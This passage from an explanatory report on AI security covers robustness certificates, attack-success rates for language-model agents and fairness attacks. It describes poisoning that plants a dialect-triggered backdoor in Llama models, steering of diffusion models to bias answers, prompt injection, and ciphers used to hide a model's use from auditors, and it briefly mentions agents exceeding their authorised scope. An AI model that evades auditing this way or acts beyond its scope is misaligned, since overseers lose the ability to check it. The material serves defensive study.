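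A good test therefore assumes that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such adaptive attackers might get past any single AI-specific defence published by then, and recommended combining several measures at different levels. A seller who tests a new defence only against older attacks has not tested the most important case, which is an attacker who adapts to that defence.

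### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to do this for large image classifiers. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. The network and the vote together are called the smoothed classifier.

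Suppose the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

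With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how many votes can switch. In this example, a change of size 0.32 leaves the top answer with at least 74% of the vote. At 0.64 the guarantee falls to 50%, and the runner-up could tie.

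A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. An attacker who changed every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture equally could change each by less than 0.5.

The certificate has other limits too:

- It covers only changes measured by Euclidean length. A slight rotation moves almost every pixel and can easily fall outside the radius.
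- It applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company that skips the vote to save time loses the guarantee.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that the answer is right. The theorem makes no assumptions about the underlying network, which could even contain a backdoor.
- The computer has to estimate pA from a sample. In the main experiments, there was up to a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large.
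- In practice, the classifier abstains when the vote is close. An attacker may be able to force it to abstain often, even with a change smaller than R.

Because of the last limit, the certificate protects integrity but not availability. An attacker who makes the classifier abstain denies users an answer without causing a wrong one.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. Apart from a small chance of error in the sampling, these percentages are lower limits on robust accuracy. A test with a known attack gives an upper limit, so a buyer who has both for the same model and the same set of changes knows the true figure lies between them.

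### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Making a classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training. Its error rate therefore rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, and users would encounter the extra errors every day, whether or not anyone attacked. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. The classifier that Cohen and colleagues used for a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, while the one for a radius of 3.0, which needed more noise, had an accuracy of 44%.

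Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some problems make the trade-off between robustness and accuracy unavoidable. In their example, a classifier chooses between two labels. One strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it much. Many other clues are nearly useless alone, but their average is almost always right. The attacker can reverse that average by changing each weak clue slightly.

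A classifier has to rely on the weak clues to be right at least 99% of the time. The strong clue is wrong in five of every 100 cases, and the classifier can make at most one mistake, so it must follow the weak clues over the strong one in at least four of those five. An attacker then reverses the weak clues in the other 95 cases. These now look just like the cases in which the strong clue is wrong, so the classifier follows the weak clues to the wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attacker.

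More data would not help, because the conflict is in the problem itself. But Tsipras and colleagues designed the problem to have this conflict, and they do not claim that every real task has it. When they trained on only a few pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, though the benefit faded as they added data. By contrast, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The trade-off is common enough that a team should expect it, but the team has to measure how large it is on its own task.

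*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the error rate under attack into natural error, which the model makes even without an attack, and boundary error, which the attacker adds. The CIFAR10 network was wrong 54.2% of the time under the strongest attack, with 12.7 points coming from natural error and 41.5 from boundary error.

### Attack success rate for language models and agents

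Robust accuracy is difficult to apply to language models because there is no obvious set S. Someone who sends an invoice to a payment agent can write whatever they like on it, and changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning. Many requests also have no single correct answer. Testers therefore often report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated threat model. For the payment agent, the goal might be a transfer to the wrong account.

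The first thing to check is what the rate counts. Suppose testers try ten attacks on each of 100 payment tasks, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 4%. If at least one attack succeeds on 25 of the tasks, the rate per task is 25%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants the agent to look safe will prefer the 4%. The image results have the same ambiguity. The CIFAR10 network was wrong on 54.2% of all pictures under attack, but the attacker succeeded on only about 48% of those it classified correctly without an attack.

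The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose one company reports a 2% success rate for a single attempt, and another reports 30% within 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against the first company's model 87% of the time. The second company's figure corresponds to less than 0.4% per attempt. This conversion is rough, so both companies should ideally report results for the same number of attempts.

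A report should also state what the attacker knew and whether they could adjust their attack after a failed attempt. A fixed list of old jailbreaks is a weak test for the same reason a one-step search was a weak test of image classifiers. A stronger test lets skilled people or an automated attacker see the model's responses and revise their attempts. The report should also state whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole product, with its filters and account limits, since a filter can lower the rate of successful attacks without making the model more robust.

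If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A low rate also does not account for attacks the testers did not try, or for an agent that exceeds its authorised scope when nobody is attacking it.

For these reasons, no single figure describes how robust language models are. The rates that developers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, are comparable only if the goals, attempts, attacker knowledge and safeguards are similar. The robustness of watermarks likewise depends on which edits the tester allows.

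### A separate property or a measure of integrity

Whether robustness passes the separate-failure test depends on how integrity is defined. To use an adversarial example, an attacker alters a picture they own and submits it in the normal way. The weights and training data are unchanged, no secret has leaked, and the system answers on time. If integrity means only that nobody has altered the data, the triad holds and robustness is a separate property, but if it also includes system integrity, the attack is an integrity failure.

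The second reading is better for AI systems because, without it, the triad would not cover the most studied attack on machine learning, and a list of properties would need a new entry for something that the older idea of system integrity already describes. Berghoff and colleagues also treat robustness as one of several aspects related to integrity. In a later paper, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues defined secure learning as performing well in adversarial conditions, which is close to what robust accuracy measures.

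Adversarial robustness is therefore best understood as a measure of system integrity under attack. It is incomplete because it usually covers only attacks through the model's inputs. A network with a backdoor can score well on a robustness test if the testers do not know the trigger. The measure also counts errors that are not integrity failures, such as the 12.7 points of natural error in the CIFAR10 result. Boundary error is more useful to a security team because it counts only the mistakes that an attacker causes.

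It still makes sense to give robustness its own line in a security plan, because checking files for changes won't reveal that an attacker can fool the model by altering a few pixels. The line should specify the changes or attempts the attacker is allowed, what the attacker knows, and the lowest score the team will accept. Robustness to changed conditions belongs in the reliability plan, with its own test.

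## 2016 to 2021: fairness as something an attacker can damage

Robust accuracy gives every test example the same weight, so a model can score well overall while failing one small group of people far more often than everyone else. Researchers first studied this kind of failure as a question of fairness, and usually assumed it was accidental. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) pointed out that most methods for making models fairer assumed a benevolent developer trying to remove discrimination, and they studied what happens when someone deliberately tries to introduce it.

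Much of the earlier debate concerned COMPAS, a tool that gives American courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Defenders replied that the tool was fair because similar shares of Black and white defendants with the same score went on to be arrested. These findings could both be true because the two sides used different measures of fairness.

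### Two ways to measure the gap

A group fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups of people. The demographic parity difference, also known as the statistical parity difference, is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

| P(approved given group A) − P(approved given group B) |

It does not account for whether the applicants were qualified. The equalised odds difference accounts for this by comparing people with the same true outcome. To calculate it, a tester finds the gap between the groups' approval rates among qualified applicants, then among unqualified applicants, and takes the larger gap.

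Some papers use only the gap among qualified applicants, which they call the equal opportunity difference, and others average the two gaps. "EOD" can stand for either equalised odds or equal opportunity, so readers should check the formula before comparing results.

A hypothetical bank receives 9,000 loan applications from group A, where 6,000 applicants are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, where 600 are. Its model approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B. An attacker then tampers with the model so that it rejects 120 qualified applicants in group B whom it would otherwise have approved, without changing any other decision.

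| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) |
| Approved in group B | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| Demographic parity difference | 6 points | 18 points |
| Qualified applicants approved in group A | 4,950 of 6,000 (82.5%) | 4,950 of 6,000 (82.5%) |
| Qualified applicants approved in group B | 480 of 600 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
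| Unqualified applicants approved, both groups | 15% | 15% |
| Equalised odds difference | 2.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Overall accuracy | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy in group B | 82% | 70% |

Group B's accuracy falls by 12 points, but the group makes up only a tenth of the applicants, so overall accuracy falls by just 1.2 points. The bank might attribute that smaller drop to a change in the economy. The damage is much easier to see when the bank measures group B's accuracy separately.

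The attack also pushes the bank below a threshold that American regulators use. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's rate. In the example, the attack lowers this ratio from 90% to 70%.

These comparisons need enough people in each group. With 1,000 applicants in group B, a 12-point fall in the approval rate is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 applicants a month, the rate could easily move that much between months without any attack.

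### Why a team has to choose a metric

The COMPAS dispute led Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, to ask whether a score could satisfy both sides. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be positive cases (people who repay a loan, for example).
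- **Balance for the positive class:** people who turn out to be positive cases should have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the same should hold for people who turn out to be negative cases.

The tool's defenders relied on calibration, while its critics objected to its lack of balance, a version of equalised odds for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate (share of positive cases).

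The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a share p of a group will repay their loans. Let x be the average score of those who repay and y the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal p, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, the equation gives them different values of y, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0).

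For example, suppose that half of group A and 30% of group B will repay, and that those who repay have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. If the system is calibrated, those who default average 0.30 in group A and about 0.13 in group B. The defaulters in group A therefore look like better risks than those in group B, although both defaulted.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges and loan officers as well as software. It does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

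Demographic parity, a separate condition, conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. If the bank approved 80% of qualified applicants and 15% of unqualified ones in each group, its equalised odds difference would be zero. It would still approve 58.3% of group A and 54% of group B, because a larger share of group A is qualified.

The choice of metric matters for security because an attacker can do harm without changing the metric a team monitors. Suppose the attacker makes the bank's model refuse the same 120 qualified people in group B but also approve 120 unqualified people in that group. Group B's approval rate stays at 54% and the demographic parity difference at 6 points, but the equalised odds difference rises from 2.5 to 30 points, because the model now approves 45% of unqualified applicants in group B and 15% in group A. A requirement that says only that the model must be "fair"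 doesn't specify which metric to monitor.

### The first attacks on fairness

The early attacks all used data poisoning. In the method of Solans and colleagues, the attacker takes a real record, reverses its label and adds it to the training set. The attacker then adjusts the record's other values in small steps, within the range found in the real data, and chooses each step to make the retrained model refuse more people in the disadvantaged group and approve more in the advantaged group.

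Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two attacks that make a model less fair by adding records to its training data. In the simpler "anchoring" attack, the attacker picks, say, a woman with good credit and adds records that closely match hers but have a bad-credit label, and does the reverse for a man with bad credit. The model learns from these records to treat similar women as worse risks and similar men as better ones. The "influence" attack searches for records that raise a weighted sum of the model's error and its unfairness, so the attacker can choose how much of each to cause.

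Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied attacks on models trained to meet a fairness condition. The weaker attacker they considered can choose which genuine records to add to the training set but cannot invent or edit any.

| Experiment | Data and groups | What the attacker has | Planted records | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
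| Solans and colleagues | COMPAS records of 6,167 people; also artificial data | Full access, or only similar data and a substitute model | Varying shares | Both fairness gaps grew, with a smaller effect on accuracy |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | German credit, COMPAS and drug-use records; men and women | The training data and, for the influence attack, the model | Up to one for each clean record | Demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps grew |
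| Chang and colleagues | COMPAS; Black and white defendants | The training data, the type of model and its fairness condition | 10% of the number of clean records | Equalised odds difference rose from 6 to 37 points in a model trained to be fair |

The most surprising result is from Chang and colleagues, whose attack did the most harm to models trained under the strictest fairness condition. A fairness condition gives small groups more weight in training, so each record in a small group has more influence on the model. The strongest attack put most of its planted records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. It raised the fairness gap on new data from 7 to 53 points in a model that had to meet the condition exactly on its training data, but only from 21 to 26 in an ordinary model.

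That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attack on the fair models took their fairness condition into account and the attack on the ordinary model did not. When Chang and colleagues used the ordinary attack on both, the gap reached 30 points in the fair model from the table and 26 in the ordinary one, and results varied by seven or eight points from run to run. They had also removed the hardest cases from the main data beforehand, so the figures are a poor guide to real court records. But before the attack, the fair model's gap had been 15 points smaller than the ordinary model's, and the attack eliminated that advantage.

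Studies by Solans and colleagues and by Mehrabi and colleagues found that attacks designed to reduce accuracy damaged fairness much less than attacks aimed at fairness. A company that tests its defences only against accuracy attacks may therefore miss attacks on fairness. Solans and colleagues also showed that an attacker with limited knowledge of the target model could succeed by preparing the attack on a substitute model, although the attack became erratic, and easier to notice, once planted records exceeded about 20%. It also worked on several other types of model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

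### Results from 2025 and 2026

The early papers suggested that an attacker could make a model unfair without much affecting its accuracy. Later tests give that claim mixed support. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tested a new attack on four types of model and three datasets, adding one poisoned record for every clean one. The demographic parity difference rose by 11 to 79 points, but accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and by more than 18 in all but one case. They argue that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness, but a bank would probably investigate or refuse to use a model whose accuracy had fallen by 18 points or more.

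In their comparison tests, they ran the random version of the anchoring attack and chose the planted data that best preserved accuracy. In one COMPAS test, the demographic parity difference rose by 15.5 points while accuracy fell by only 0.3, so the attack was better hidden than the one on the imagined bank. In seven of the 12 tests, however, the same method reduced the difference, so an attacker could not rely on it.

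Organisations that train a model together face a related risk. Hospitals, for instance, may each train on their own patients' records and combine the results, so that no hospital sees another's records. A dishonest participant can send in a harmful update. *Fairis* (2026) describes an earlier attack that increased disparity by up to 90%, which would turn a 10-point gap into a 19-point one. FairFed, an existing method for making shared models fairer, failed to contain that attack. *Fairis* proposes a way of combining updates that limits each participant's influence.

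Language models need other measures, because they produce text instead of approvals and refusals. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with poisoned examples, each of which paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a toxic answer based on a stereotype. This is a form of backdoor, but the attacker does not need to supply the trigger, because people set it off by writing in their own dialect.

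Adding 200 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones raised the larger model's toxicity score from 5.3 to 35.1 on prompts in this dialect, and from 0.8 to 4.5 on the same prompts in standard English. Abbas and colleagues describe standard English as largely unaffected. The attack does look narrowly targeted when measured by the absolute increase, but much less so when measured by ratio, since both scores grew about sixfold.

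The results also varied in ways that nobody has explained. When the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 66.1 on prompts in the dialect, while the larger one scored only 2.4, less than before any poisoning. This does not fit their suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable. The experiment shows that such an attack can work on a small model, but not how a leading commercial model would behave.

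An attacker may not need to touch the training data. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes an attack on diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over many rounds. As the model writes, the attacker's program tracks how likely it is to give a chosen demographic answer and pushes the model's internal calculations towards that answer as strongly as needed. The attack shifted answers by up to 37 percentage points and took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. It doesn't change the weights, so an auditor who tested a clean copy of the model would find nothing wrong. The paper therefore calls for audits that also cover the software running the model.

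### Security problem or separate discipline

Mehrabi and colleagues argue that fairness metrics matter as much as accuracy because an adversary can manipulate them. They suggest that an attacker might bias loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency. In the second case, the attacker wants people to notice the unfairness, so the agency would need to show that an attack had caused it.

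The opposing view is that fairness is a separate discipline and that security already covers the part involving attackers. Qi and colleagues fit this view fairly well. They list biased output among the harms that safety work tries to prevent, classify training-data poisoning under integrity, and mention fairness researchers as a distinct community. Security staff have no special knowledge of which groups to compare or which fairness condition to give up. Most unfairness also involves no attacker, and a company that treats fairness as part of security might neglect those cases.

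Keeping the two teams entirely apart would also cause problems, because their fixes interfere with each other. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that giving extra weight to an underrepresented group can make its members easier targets for adversarial examples. It can also make the model memorise their records more strongly, which makes membership inference easier. Adversarial training, in turn, can widen the differences in accuracy between classes. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) defines fairness as equal robustness, so that a small malicious change is no more likely to fool the model about one group than another. A security team could measure this by reporting robust accuracy for each group.

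The separate-failure test helps show what an attack on fairness adds to the triad. Suppose an employee's job is to send past loan files to the team that trains the bank's model. The employee sends only genuine files, but picks ones that will make the model refuse qualified people in group B. The attack leaks no secrets, and the service stays up. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Integrity means unaltered data | Integrity includes system integrity |
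|---|---|---|
| An employee selects genuine files to bias the model | Separate failure | Failure of integrity |
| An intruder reverses labels in the training data | Failure of integrity | Failure of integrity |
| An intruder changes the software that runs the model, to steer its answers | Failure of integrity, because software counts as data here | Failure of integrity |
| Old loan files reflect past prejudice, and nobody has tampered with anything | No attack, so the test does not apply | No attack, so the test does not apply |

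Under the narrow definition of integrity, only the employee's selection of genuine files is a separate failure. For AI systems, the definition should include system integrity, which makes every deliberate attack in the table an integrity failure, because the bank intended its model to approve qualified applicants and somebody manipulated it into refusing some of them. Fairness therefore does not need to be a new security property. The reason to include it in a security plan is that a group fairness metric can reveal an integrity failure that overall accuracy hides, provided the bank has chosen the metric and recorded its normal value.

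The bank with prejudiced old files also has a serious problem, and its refused applicants are harmed just as much as if someone had intended the result. It needs better data or a different decision rule, because stronger protection against intruders would only preserve the biased files. A fairness metric cannot distinguish this case from an attack, since either could produce the same 18-point gap. To find out which one caused the gap, the bank could retrain the model on files it held before the gap appeared and check who supplied the newer ones.

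## 2019 to 2024: narrow, broad and optional definitions of AI security

While some researchers were working out how to attack a model's fairness, public bodies were listing the qualities an AI system needs to be trusted. The lists included security, fairness, robustness and accountability, and readers had to decide which of these qualities the security team was responsible for. Some authors limited AI security to the triad, while others extended it to most of the listed qualities. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed the triad with two optional additions.

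The choice affects who does and funds the work. Qi and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that counted robustness as a safety characteristic but excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded that research separately. The choice also matters in diplomacy, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security. Two governments could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" with different ideas about whether that includes protection against attackers.

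### Lists of qualities for trustworthy AI

In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed seven characteristics for AI systems, as Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) report in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*: human control, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

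NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, also lists seven properties. A trustworthy system gives valid and reliable results, is safe, and is secure and resilient. People can explain and interpret what it does, and somebody is accountable for it and open about how it works. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, with harmful bias controlled. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, since a system that gives wrong answers is useless however well it is protected. By July 2026, NIST was revising the framework.

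These are not lists of security properties, because many of the failures they cover, such as a model being inaccurate or unexplainable, can happen without an attacker. NIST gives security a single entry, which defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The entry names adversarial examples and data poisoning as common concerns. NIST puts robustness under validity and reliability, and defines it as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. It therefore mostly separates attacks from changed conditions, and uses the word "robustness" only for the latter.

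NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. Making a system easier to interpret may reduce privacy. For instance, a bank that explains a loan refusal by describing similar past borrowers could reveal something about them. Techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy when data are scarce, which affects decisions about fairness. A team can measure such a trade-off, but NIST says the choice of which side to favour still depends on the values at stake. The team should be open about that choice and able to justify it.

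NIST also says in the framework that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting". A system's developer and the organisation that deploys it may also see the same characteristic differently. Yet NIST says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and that neglecting them can make harm more likely and more severe. These claims are consistent if a weak characteristic matters only where it applies, but then somebody has to decide which ones apply. NIST asks for a contextual assessment informed by a broad set of interested parties, and leaves the decision to them.

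### ENISA's narrow and broad scopes

Bezombes and colleagues wrote their study for the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) to find out which technical standards already covered AI security. They described two possible scopes for the study.

The narrow definition of AI security is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's assets (its AI components and their associated data and processes) from design to retirement. The broad definition supports and complements this with "trustworthiness features" such as data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

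The study adopts the narrow interpretation but also considers the broad one, although its executive summary describes the whole approach as a broad view of cybersecurity. Bezombes and colleagues add the broad scope because they consider the links between cybersecurity and trustworthiness too complex to ignore. They give no separate reason for starting from the narrow one, but their analysis suggests a practical reason. They argue that AI is essentially software, so existing security standards can apply to it with some guidance, and most of those standards were written to protect the triad.

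Their examples show how the two scopes depend on each other. A person who monitors an AI system for ordinary faults may also notice strange behaviour caused by an attack. A company that records where its data came from can trace bad records whether an employee entered them by mistake or an intruder planted them. Users who know a system's normal accuracy can investigate when it changes, although Bezombes and colleagues add that this check works better against large-scale attacks than against narrowly targeted ones. For the imagined bank in the section on fairness, an attack on one small group barely changed overall accuracy.

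Security also supports trustworthiness in return. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when the study appeared, required high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while operating. These logs are poor evidence if an intruder can rewrite them. Bezombes and colleagues point out that the logs probably contain sensitive data, so they too need protection under the triad.

The narrow and broad scopes overlap more than their definitions suggest. Bezombes and colleagues' table of attacks lists evasion, the use of adversarial examples, under integrity, which belongs to the narrow scope. But robustness is one of the features that distinguish the broad scope. Measuring how well a model resists adversarial examples therefore falls within both, and a manager who approves only "narrow" security work could either allow or refuse it.

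CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for the EU, had divided the work in much the same way. They gave the narrow scope to a joint committee on cybersecurity and the extended scope to a joint committee on AI. Bezombes and colleagues saw a risk that the two committees would handle trustworthiness separately, for example when deciding how to check that a product complies with the law.

They also found gaps that affect both scopes. Quality standards covered the traceability of processes, but in 2023 the traceability of data and AI components over their whole life cycle was still largely unaddressed. A developer may combine data from many sources and then build on someone else's model, and each step makes it harder to find where a fault came from. The main security and quality standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, apply to an organisation as a whole, so a buyer who sees either certificate learns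 something about the seller's management but not whether a particular model resists a particular attack.

### The triad alone, and the triad plus misuse

For *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, the British government commissioned Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast to review what academics, companies, governments and standards bodies had published on the subject. The team set a stricter scope, considering only risks that involve a malicious attacker and threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. It excluded safety, reliability, trustworthiness, bias and explainability.

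The review needed limits like these because it started with about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023. It analysed 415, of which 323 were academic papers. Its academic search terms included "membership inference", "model extraction" and "robustness" but no term for auditing, watermarking or fairness. Including "robustness" shows that a strict triad can still cover much of what earlier researchers had measured, provided an attacker is involved.

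Bias is harder to place under these rules. Bias that a model learns from a bank's old files, which reflect past prejudice, clearly falls outside them. But if somebody poisons the training data to make the model refuse one group, the attack meets both conditions, a malicious attacker and a failure of integrity, even though bias is on the list of exclusions. The attack would count as poisoning, so a reader who looked only for "bias" would not find it.

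The findings also offer some support for keeping the scope small. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues judged most academic threat models unrealistic. Of the papers they reviewed, 60% assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, and a quarter assumed one who could easily interfere with training. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on protecting the triad in AI systems by the end of 2023, but the review found no evaluation of defences outside the laboratory and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. A team might reasonably deal with those three properties before taking on more, although the reviewers do not make that argument.

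NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is nearly as strict. For predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, it uses only the triad, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. According to the taxonomy, researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's weights or design and the exposure of the people in its training data.

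For generative AI, the 2025 edition also includes misuse enablement, the goal of getting around the owner's restrictions, such as instructions in a system prompt or training that teaches a model to refuse. According to Cisco, two of whose staff helped write the 2025 edition, the previous edition had already added misuse violations for generative AI.

Misuse enablement is a single category for every forbidden use, such as designing a weapon or writing a fraudulent letter. Vassilev and colleagues argue that one category is enough because the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same across models and types of misuse. The taxonomy can therefore cover the techniques without listing every harm a developer might want to prevent.

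One technique can also serve several goals. The taxonomy's index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Because these categories are attackers' goals, adding a fourth does not commit NIST to recognizing a fourth security property. A team could use NIST's categories to sort the attacks it expects and the triad to decide what to protect.

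### The optional additions of 2024

Qi and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to persuade people who manage AI risks to consider both safety and security, and the main text describes security using the triad alone. They propose additional properties only in an appendix headed "Optional Expansion beyond CIA Triad". There they say that the triad covers the major security aspects of AI systems, and that practitioners can optionally use supplementary properties "to underscore certain specialized security aspects". They mention several such properties but name only two, auditability and detectability.

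They define auditability as the ability to audit an AI system's behaviour properly. In their first example, someone should be able to check that a model running on a commercial cloud server is not providing illegal services. They also say that a model's owner should be able to detect malicious misuse, to improve the system and hold those responsible to account. They call auditability "security-critical" because attackers may hide what they are doing.

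Adversarial reprogramming is one way to hide what a model is being used for. The attacker embeds a small image of a handwritten digit in an ordinary photograph, too faintly for a person to see, and submits the photograph to a model trained only to classify photographs. An auditor would see a routine request, but the model is classifying the hidden digit. With a language model, the attacker can write requests in Morse code or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the model can reply in the same code. Qi and colleagues expect that attackers may eventually teach models ciphers that nobody else knows.

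Detectability means that people can tell when content was made by an AI system. Qi and colleagues call it an emerging requirement for advanced generative AI. They accept that it can be classed under data integrity, but point out that the data at risk usually belong to someone else, such as the recipient of a forged message, while the model's own data may be untouched. Watermarks are one means of detection, and researchers have since developed tests of how well they survive editing.

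Neither robustness nor fairness is on the optional list. Qi and colleagues place resistance to adversarial examples under system integrity, so an attacker must not be able to make a traffic-sign model read a stop sign as a speed limit. They place robustness to changed conditions under safety. The two categories overlap slightly, because their appendix on safety includes keeping a model's protections consistent to block jailbreaks.

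They treat fairness partly as a safety matter and partly as a separate discipline. Their discussion of who benefits suggests why fairness fits poorly into a list of security properties. A company may save money with an unfair hiring tool, and the applicants it favors also gain. Security staff usually protect a system on behalf of its owner, but here the owner may benefit from the fault.

The table below shows where each source puts five qualities.

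| Quality | Expert group, 2019 | NIST framework, 2023 | Bezombes and colleagues, 2023 | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting inputs chosen by an attacker | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Integrity, in the narrow scope | System integrity |
| Coping with changed conditions | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Robustness, in the broad scope | Safety |
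| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not listed, though data quality covers some bias | Safety, and a separate discipline |
| Tracing or examining what a system did | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Traceability and oversight, in the broad scope | Auditability, optional |
| Recognising AI-generated content | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Detectability, optional |

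Qi and colleagues do not explain why they chose these two properties over explainability or oversight, which appear on the broader lists. One likely reason is that both chosen properties involve an adversary who wants to conceal what a model is doing or where content came from, whereas a model can be hard to explain even when no one is trying to hide anything.

### The case for optional status

Qi and colleagues make only two statements in support of treating additional properties as optional: that the triad covers the main concerns, and that an extra name can emphasise a specialised aspect. Readers have to infer the rest of the case from other parts of the paper and from other sources.

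Few systems need every addition. The imagined bank gains nothing by adopting detectability, because its model produces a credit score that nobody will mistake for a person's work. Detectability matters far more for the public text-and-image generator. A universal list would make the bank add a section to its security plan that doesn't apply, and people who fill in such sections tend to stop reading the others. NIST's remark that it is rare for all characteristics to apply in every setting supports this argument, although NIST was discussing trustworthiness in general.

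Adding a security property also has drawbacks, and it can weaken confidentiality, integrity or availability. To audit a chatbot, the provider has to keep some record of conversations that need to stay confidential, and the provider itself may be the adversary. A provider that logs everything to make the chatbot auditable gives thieves and its own staff more data to target. If every added property were compulsory, a team could not leave out auditability for a service where it judged that the records would do more harm than good, such as a helpline for abuse victims.

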